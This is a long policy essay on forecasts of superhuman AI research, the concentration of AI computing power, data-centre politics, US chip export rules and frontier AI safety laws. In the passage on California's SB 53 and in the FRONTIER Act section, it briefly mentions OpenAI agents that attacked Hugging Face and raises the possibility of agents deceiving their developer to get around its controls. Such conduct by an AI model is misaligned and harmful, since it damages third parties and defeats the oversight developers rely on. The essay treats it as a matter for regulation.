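The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Before this update, even the member who expected the superhuman AI researcher soonest had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

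Their main evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside, interviewing employees and examining data on test scores, computing power and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

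Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. That estimate depends heavily on which models are counted. When METR included other developers' models in its analysis, the total speed-up was only 1.4, and if AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily tell which estimate is right.

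The forecasters used several methods to estimate a date from the speed-up. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and the group's full model, adjusted to match METR's figure, gives February 2027. The dates are close together, but the methods share much of their data, so an error at Anthropic could affect them all. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The model may have been too cautious, or METR's figure may be too high.

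Sentinel, a group that watches for emerging catastrophes, has also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). Its forecast rests mainly on the judgement of experienced forecasters, many of them from a successful team called Samotsvety. They are used to following current events such as wars and cyberattacks, which have many more historical precedents than a machine that does research.

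Such forecasts are hard to dismiss on their record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Most other people expected too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the next 18 months of progress. He found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it by more. Heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

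A date of 2027 or 2028 is therefore a serious possibility, though far from certain. If it proved right, one developer might pull far ahead of the others, and many workers might lose their bargaining power, before the Congress elected in November 2026 finished its two-year term.

### The case for patience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative. But they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that people and organisations change more slowly than models do and will set the pace of social change. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If a drug takes four years to design and eight to test, AI that designed it overnight would shorten the wait by only a third, and people would have to redesign the testing to shorten it further.

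*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything without escaping human control. American factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the big gains in productivity came only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. A call centre that buys AI must similarly rewrite its contracts with clients, connect old databases and decide who answers for mistakes.

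Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is about to take over AI research. Most tests of that ability use tasks with easily checked answers, and models have improved rapidly on them. When the researchers gave AI agents open-ended research projects, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve, so the result may not hold for long. It is still consistent with METR's estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks.

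Their argument may be weakest for AI research, however, because a developer that improves its own software needs no clinical trial or new factory layout. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. One could still appear, for instance if testing new ideas took more computing power than the company had.

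Kapoor and colleagues argue for patience, but they also want deep reforms to institutions and much more spending on society's ability to absorb shocks. They object to rules that protect existing jobs and professions for their own sake, such as bans on legal advice from AI. Their case is strongest on labour. If most employers need until the early 2030s to reorganise around AI, a law passed in 2029 would still reach most workers while they had jobs to protect.

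The case for waiting is much weaker for ownership than for jobs, because investors act on what they expect AI to do. Hyperscalers sign leases years before their customers have reorganised, and Anthropic's shareholders gained on its first day of trading, long before most companies had changed how they work. Slow adoption could delay job losses by a decade without delaying the concentration of sites, power and shares by much.

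### Weighing action against delay

A simple calculation puts the two halves of Collingridge's dilemma side by side. Let *V* be the value of the right rule, *q* the chance that waiting closes the option, *e* the chance that an early rule is wrong and *R* the cost of undoing it. A government that acts now gets *V* − *e* × *R* on average, because it pays to correct its mistakes. One that waits learns what the right rule is but may no longer be able to adopt it, so it gets *V* − *q* × *V*. Acting now is therefore better if

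*q* × *V* > *e* × *R*

Suppose *V* is 100, *e* is 0.4 and *R* is 20. The average loss from early mistakes is then 8. If there is a 30% chance that the option will close, the average loss from waiting is 30 and the government should act. If the chance is 5%, the average loss from waiting is 5 and the government should wait. The two losses are equal at 8%, so officials only need to agree on whether the chance is above or below 8%.

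Governments can't do much about *q* where it depends on technology, but they can lower *R* by writing rules that are easy to change. If undoing a mistake cost 5 instead of 20, acting would be worthwhile at any *q* above 2%. Collingridge gave similar advice, preferring choices whose errors are quick to find and cheap to correct. The EU has shown that rules can be changed, at least before they take effect, by postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

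The calculation leaves out the harm a bad rule does before its repeal and the benefits people miss while a government waits. It also assumes that officials can always undo an early mistake. The internet tax ban gives reason to doubt that. If half the mistaken rules became permanent, and each of those caused the full loss of 100, the average loss from a mistake would be 60 instead of 20. Acting would then make sense only if *q* were above 24%.

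Using a single *V* also hides disagreement about who should gain. A union may place a high value on a rule that moves $50 billion from shareholders to workers, while an investor may give it a negative value, even if they agree on every probability.

A government can also take useful steps without adopting a full rule. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy from RAND, an American research organisation, for spending money now to keep options open. It includes tracking where computing power is, building regulatory expertise and preparing emergency plans. In the example, a measure that cut *q* from 30% to 5% would be worth up to 25, even if nobody yet knew the right rule.

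By this reasoning, conditions on new data-centre sites and basic powers over frontier developers are the most urgent. Sites are filling up now, and a duty to report or a power to inspect is easy to repeal. Governments can probably still choose to regulate developers, since *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that the median expert saw a 50% chance of a major government restricting an AI release by 2030. Congress can wait longer than the courts to settle copyright. Labour law can probably wait longest, unless the forecasts for 2027 prove right. The dates below are estimates and would change with the pace of AI progress.

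| Decision | What locks in | By when | How it could be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute access | Sites, grid connections and long leases; chips much less | 2027 to 2029, as signed leases begin | Access rules, with pressure to compensate owners; new conditions when companies replace chips or need permits |
| Duties of frontier developers | One developer's lead; a federal ban on state rules; dangerous models already released as open weights | 2027 or 2028 on the fastest forecasts, the 2030s on slower ones | New laws or a repealed ban; nobody can recall open weights |
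| Payment for training data | Appeal rulings and the contracts that rely on them; expired claims | Three years for most individual claims; the late 2020s for precedent | An act of Congress, mainly for future copying; a later Supreme Court ruling |
| Labour protection | Workers' loss of leverage; exemptions written into early laws | The early 2030s if employers adopt slowly, sooner if AI replaces experts by 2028 | New laws or union contracts, but these rarely restore lost pay or careers |

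## Does wider access to compute spread the gains?

Governments may have until 2029 to set conditions on who can use the data centres that companies are now leasing. It is unclear whether such conditions would spread the gains from AI. A start-up with a thousand cheap chips may still be unable to compete with Anthropic, and a law firm doesn't need chips if it can buy a good model at a fair price.

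### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the total. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

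Nobody keeps a register of AI chips, so these are estimates. Epoch AI starts with chip makers' sales and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak speed on 8-bit calculations by the H100's. Google's seventh-generation chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch then runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median. For Google's own chips, which make up most of its fleet, 90% of the results fall between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

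The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, which would add about half a percentage point at most. Rented chips could matter more, and nobody has a good count of them.

Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google and Meta use many of their own to rank adverts and posts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much computing power the leading developers used in December 2025.

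| Developer | Median estimate, million H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that between 12 and 16 million were running, which gives the five developers 38% to 51% of the working total, including 10% to 15% for OpenAI. The rest served smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, biology, robotics and much else, so use of AI chips was spread much more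 widely than ownership.

That may not last. Epoch calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI together used 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled their supply every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch offers this as an illustration, but it also thinks the two companies are the most likely cause of a 30% rise in chip rental prices in the first months of 2026. Universities and start-ups that rent chips by the hour pay the higher prices too.

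Companies that own chips gain from the shortage even when they rent to competitors. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another. If all the money were for Colossus 1, which has roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, the price would be $5.70 an hour for each. The actual price is lower because the payment also covers the second site, but Epoch suspects that Anthropic is still paying a large premium.

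### Why so few companies train the best models

Korinek and Vipra, the economists on whom the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr drew in his July speech, explain the small number of leading developers by the high fixed cost of training a model and the low cost of running it. The same model can check a contract, plan a holiday and find errors in software, so a developer can spread the fixed cost over many markets. A simple formula gives the number of developers that a market can support:

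largest number of developers = total yearly margin over running costs / yearly fixed cost of one developer

If customers worldwide pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $5 billion a year to stay at the frontier (both invented figures), six developers can break even. If that fixed cost triples while the $30 billion margin doubles, only four can. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier training has roughly tripled each year, and they see a growing tendency towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve a market more cheaply than several. But the market is growing too. Anthropic's revenue rose about tenfold in 2025. Korinek and Vipra do not know whether the fixed cost or the expected profit will grow faster.

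They also think AI differs from social media, where each new user makes a platform more attractive to others. One ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. The leader's main advantage is more likely to come from using its own best model to build the next one.

When Korinek and Vipra circulated a draft of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered running costs. Such rapid change is a reason to be wary of confident forecasts. Korinek and Vipra still worry about market concentration, because many digital platforms also competed at a loss for years before a few survivors began to collect monopoly profits.

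Open-weight models make that outcome less likely. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reports that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. A call centre satisfied with four-month-old capabilities can download an open model and pay only to run it. If that costs $1,000 a month, a closed developer with an equally good model can't charge much more, except for convenience or support. A bank defending itself against the newest hacking tools has less choice, because four months may be too long to wait.

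An open model still needs chips, so it takes rent from the developer but not from the cloud owner, and may even add to the cloud owner's rent by bringing in customers. The three companies that control about two-thirds of the cloud market do compete. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, Amazon lost two percentage points of market share and Google gained two, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026).

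### Public computing

Governments can give people computing power directly. The United States does this mainly for scientists, through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which matches researchers with computers and cloud credits from federal agencies and companies. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. NSF says the centre will coordinate providers, run the website and train users. None of these tasks adds computing capacity.

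A second programme, *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), offers about $100 million for some ten regional hubs, at $4 million to $12 million each, usually over five years. The grants pay for technical staff, training and coordination, but not for chips, data or cloud services. Universities must raise the money for those from their states, companies and donors, and must show that they have it or are getting it. States that can already afford a computing centre will therefore find it easiest to win a grant. Businesses can join a hub as partners, but the programme gives start-ups no computing power of their own.

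Suppose NSF did spend the whole $100 million on rented chips, at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour for an H100:

$100,000,000 / ($2.50 × 8,760 hours) = about 4,600 chips for a year

That is less than 0.1% of Google's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. If the 2026 price rise applied in full, an hour would cost $3.25 and the money would rent 3,500 chips. At the lower price, the same money spread over five years would rent about 900.

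A programme of this size could not produce a rival to OpenAI, but it could transform academic research. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Dividing 4,600 chips among the 900 teams in the NAIRR pilot would give each team about five more for a year. Most of the benefits could still go to well-equipped institutions. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on shared national systems.

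California is still planning its public computing cluster, CalCompute. Its 2025 AI safety law set up a consortium to design the cluster, with a report due by January 2027, but provided no money to build it. The European Commission announced a more ambitious plan in February 2025, a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, financed by public and private investors. If those chips were 2.3 times as fast as an H100, the five sites together would match the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025. European developers and universities would gain access they now lack, though Anthropic will have several times as much computing power by the time the sites open.

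India subsidises the rental of privately owned chips. By early 2026 its national AI programme had signed up more than 38,000 chips and offered them to start-ups and researchers for around 65 rupees an hour, well under a dollar. The government covers up to 40% of the full price, so a start-up that rented 100 chips all year at that rate would receive a subsidy of roughly $400,000. Indian taxpayers fund this, and part of the money reaches Nvidia through the companies that buy its chips. The start-up's investors keep the gain unless competition forces it to pass the gain on to customers.

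In a shortage, public programmes also leave fewer chips for other buyers. An extra 4,600 tenants' chips would hardly affect the world price, but half a million might raise it. Private developers without a public discount would then pay more unless chip makers expanded production.

### Antitrust cases

Competition authorities have closely examined the deals between cloud companies and AI developers but changed little. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published a report a year later but did not order any changes. Britain's competition authority concluded in March 2025 that it could not review the Microsoft deal as a merger, because Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

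The most restrictive part of that deal, Microsoft's position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, has ended anyway. Korinek and Vipra feared that Microsoft could use this position to stifle OpenAI while building its own models. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon. It can now make its suppliers compete for its business, which probably moves some rent from cloud owners to OpenAI. Start-ups may have lost out, because a large developer can outbid them at every cloud provider it can buy from.

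European authorities are also trying to make it easier for ordinary customers to leave their cloud company. From January 2027, EU law bars cloud companies from charging for switching to a rival. The three largest companies dropped their fees for moving data out in 2024 for customers who leave altogether, so the rule may not save customers much. Rewriting software for a different cloud is usually the larger expense.

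Banning exclusive deals or switching fees does not add chips, so while every cloud is nearly full, a ban mostly changes which large company gets the capacity. If supply caught up with demand, the same ban could help start-ups and their customers a great deal, because cloud owners would have to compete to fill unused capacity.

### Export controls

Export controls deliberately narrow access. For several years the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent such chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closes that route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with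 headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

"Significant" means a total score above 12 million on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, in one data centre or across several that work as a unit. Renting that many would cost about $17 million a year at $2.50 per chip per hour. A Chinese hospital group could stay under the limit, but a company training a frontier model could not. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

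Outside China, the rule also shifts business from local cloud companies to American hyperscalers. Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with an American headquarters or parent. A Malaysian cloud company must wait for a licence that Microsoft's Malaysian data centre doesn't need. Local start-ups are left with fewer suppliers. The rule reduces the threat of restrictions elsewhere by formally repealing most of a January 2025 plan that would have limited chip sales to much of the world.

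The rule's stated purpose is security. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, says it stops companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, were responsible for writing the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

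American AI developers gain if their Chinese rivals fall behind, and other tenants gain if Chinese customers free up scarce chips. American users could lose, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power. If that happened across the industry, open models might trail by much more than four months, and closed developers could keep their prices higher for longer. A supporter of the rule can reasonably reply that security is worth this cost, which businesses and consumers would pay.

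The Washington Sun reported in early December that members of Congress were weighing stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. The Senate had attached the GAIN AI Act to its version of the previous year's bill, but negotiators dropped it. The Act would have required manufacturers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Supporters presented this as help for start-ups and universities, but it would have given them priority over Chinese buyers without lowering the price. A university with no cloud budget would have gained nothing, and hyperscalers could have bought most of the chips that became available.

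### Power bills and local votes

More data centres would relieve the compute shortage for everyone, including start-ups, but the neighbours may refuse to have them. Their most common complaint is about electricity. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from Illinois to Virginia, holds auctions to pay power stations to be available in future years. Its July 2026 auction will cost customers $16.4 billion, and the grid's independent monitor attributes $6.3 billion of that to data centres, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The AI boom’s hidden electricity bill*.

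Data centres can raise other people's bills even when they pay for all the power they use, because every customer pays the same auction price. Suppose existing customers need 100 units of capacity at $100 each, a total of $10,000. Data centres then need another 10 units, and the price rises to $150 a unit for everyone. The data centres pay $1,500, but the existing customers pay $15,000, or $5,000 more for the same supply. That extra $5,000 is a rent from AI that goes to the owners of existing power stations without passing through an AI company.

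In July the price reached its legal ceiling of $325 per megawatt per day. A household that draws 3 kilowatts when demand is highest would pay about $356 a year at that price. Data centres would account for $137 of that if they caused the same share of the household's cost as of the total cost.

Other evidence suggests smaller effects, or effects only in some places. The consultancy E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) attributes about half of an earlier jump in PJM's auction price to growing demand, mainly from data centres, and the rest to causes such as changes in market rules and power station closures. RAP, a non-profit that advises energy regulators, calculates that this jump added $100 to $200 a year to most household bills around Chicago. But Rutgers (2026) compared postal districts where a data centre had opened with others where bills had started at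 similar levels, and found a difference of only $0.90 a month, which could easily be chance. These results can all be right, because when an auction raises the price across a whole grid, bills rise in districts with and without a data centre, and a comparison between them misses the increase.

In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. In an exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions worries about land use and energy bills.

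State governments may add to the local bans. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Texas and Georgia both want to pause data centre construction, and that Democrats won control of Georgia's utility commission. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that about 45% of planned American capacity is in states likely to restrict data centres.

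A ban on data centres protects residents from noise, water use and the loss of land, but it may not keep their electricity bills down. If the developer builds in the next county on the same grid, the auction price rises just as much, and the town that refused loses the property tax. Bans also make existing sites more valuable and may enrich the companies that arrived first, because a hyperscaler with a building and a grid connection can charge more when nobody can build next door.

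Residents would probably do better to ask for something in return for their consent. Seven technology companies promised at the White House in March 2026 that their data centres would not raise household bills, but RAP points out that the pledge changes no law. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, notes that some American power markets already make large new customers sign contracts that pay for new generation over time. Ohio has a special electricity tariff for data centres, according to Marciniak's *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). With contracts like these, a town could accept a data centre without asking the people who live near it to subsidise it. A state could also require the owner to reserve some capacity for local universities, as long as it set this condition before the company signed its lease.

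Money can't settle every dispute. Marciniak notes that competition for grid capacity has delayed new housing in parts of west London. A family waiting for a flat gains little from a contract that pays for a new power station years later.

### Chips or models

For most people, access to models at a fair price matters more than access to chips. Few businesses could do anything useful with a rack of H100s. American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026. At that price, $100 million buys about 147 trillion tokens. The government could give 10 million people nearly 15 million tokens each, enough for a model to read and write around 11 million words per person. The same money could instead give 900 research teams five chips each for a year.

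Access to chips still helps keep model prices fair, because a new developer needs thousands of them to compete with existing ones. Independent scientists also need some to check developers' claims about their models. Public funding for computing therefore does the most good when it supports open-weight models and outside research. If it were spread thinly over many start-ups that want to train their own frontier models, most of it would become revenue for cloud owners.

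Low prices don't help customers whom the developer refuses to serve. OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which Korinek and Vipra say put those companies' competitors at a disadvantage. They suggest requiring developers to serve customers on equal terms, as antimonopoly scholars want for cloud companies. A developer could still withhold a model that helps people break into computers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but it would have to apply the same safety test to every applicant. The rule would impose little burden while several developers compete, and it would be far more useful if Anthropic and OpenAI came to use most of the world's chips, though by then a government might also have to cap their prices.

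## Do rules for the largest developers restrain them or protect them?

The AI laws of California, New York and the EU deal mainly with safety, by making developers publish plans and report accidents. They don't cap developers' prices or make them serve every customer on equal terms. People who want AI built quickly argue that such rules protect the companies they cover, because OpenAI can easily afford compliance staff and a challenger can't. Whether they are right depends on what each rule costs and who has to follow it.

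### Rules already on the books

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The statute, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage in one incident. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

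The developer largely writes the standard it has to meet. If its framework promises outside tests of every new model and it skips a test, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million. But if the developer drops the promise beforehand, and publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, skipping the test is not a violation.

The duty to report accidents is narrow too. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The state would have required a report on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face only if they had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

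New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally applied to models that had cost more than $100 million in computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended version closely tracks California's law. New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, so the two laws could diverge again.

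The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to the companies that build on them and adopt a copyright policy. If a developer trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

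The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, did not delay those powers. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes the amendment as revising the schedule for several high-risk obligations, which apply to uses such as screening job applicants. The extra time therefore helps companies that sell or use AI in those fields more than it helps frontier developers. Other governments have chosen lighter rules. Japan's AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties, and Britain leaves AI to its existing regulators.

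Washington's main instrument is a voluntary accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives January dates for the control standards and board reviews. Nobody can fine a company that misses a deadline, although the accord says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time.

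| Rule | Who has the main duties | Highest fine | Fine compared with Anthropic's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 8 to 24 minutes |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations, at any revenue | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 11 days |
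| White House accord | Six companies that signed | None | – |

The last column uses Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. By that measure, the state fines are trivial for the companies most likely to pay them, though the bad publicity might not be. The European fine is large enough that it could affect when a company releases a model. But its alternative maximum of €15 million is harsh on small companies, since it equals three-quarters of a year's revenue for a start-up with €20 million in sales. Such a company would probably pay far less, because the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

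### The fight over pre-emption

Many developers would like one federal law to replace the state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove this provision, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to withhold some broadband grants from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still had to comply unless a court ruled otherwise.

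Since then, members of Congress have offered federal duties in exchange for pre-empting state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have required safety frameworks and regular outside audits and, for three years, blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, whose group campaigns for AI regulation, calling this a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standard set by the states into a federal maximum.

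The sponsors narrowed the ban in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the act would bar new state duties on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, protections for children and rules on the use of AI. The June draft might well have stopped California from requiring developers to insure against disasters, but the FRONTIER Act probably would not.

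The bill would replace the state duties with stricter ones. California lets developers set their own standards, but under the bill a new Under Secretary of Commerce would write minimum requirements for their frameworks. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. At that maximum, one violation lasting a year would cost Anthropic about two days' sales. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend it for up to 90 days at a time, and a developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day.

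A developer could still release a model whose expected harm exceeded its expected benefits. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model in the earlier example, with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, would fail this test because its expected harm was twice its benefits. But the summary provides for a federal order only when the danger is imminent, and a 1% chance might not qualify.

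The same bill would also protect developers. It would replace state rules and make the Commerce Secretary's order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. These are reasonable protections against arbitrary shutdowns, but they leave little room for another agency to act if the Commerce Department is slow or too close to the industry.

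Much would depend on an office that doesn't exist yet. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for establishing the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions and then setting a 180-day deadline for several complicated sets of rules. According to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the AI auditing research institute AVERI wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticizes the bill for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could report a danger to the Under Secretary but would have no new protection against dismissal. California's protections may survive, though, because whistleblowing is not among the three subjects closed to the states.

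In November a different bipartisan group proposed letting states keep stronger laws. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls the federal standard "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

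Neither plan is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has no published bill text. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which tracks that bill up to September, shows no action after the House sent it to two committees on 23 July. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, had hoped for a committee vote that month and, after the Hugging Face incident, wanted to add rules on containing models. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, it lapses and the sponsors must introduce it again.

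So far the patchwork of state laws has burdened frontier developers less than critics feared, because New York copied so much from California. The FRONTIER Act would save them some duplicate reports, but it would help them more by assuring them that no state could adopt much stricter audits later.

### What a threshold does

If compliance costs $10 million a year, like the audit in the earlier example, it takes 2% of revenue from a developer with $500 million in sales and 0.02% from one with $50 billion. At September's average price of 68 cents per million tokens, the smaller developer would have to charge about 1.4 cents more to cover the cost, and the larger one about a hundredth of a cent more. This puts the smaller developer at a disadvantage, but a small one compared with the 41% fall in the average price over six months.

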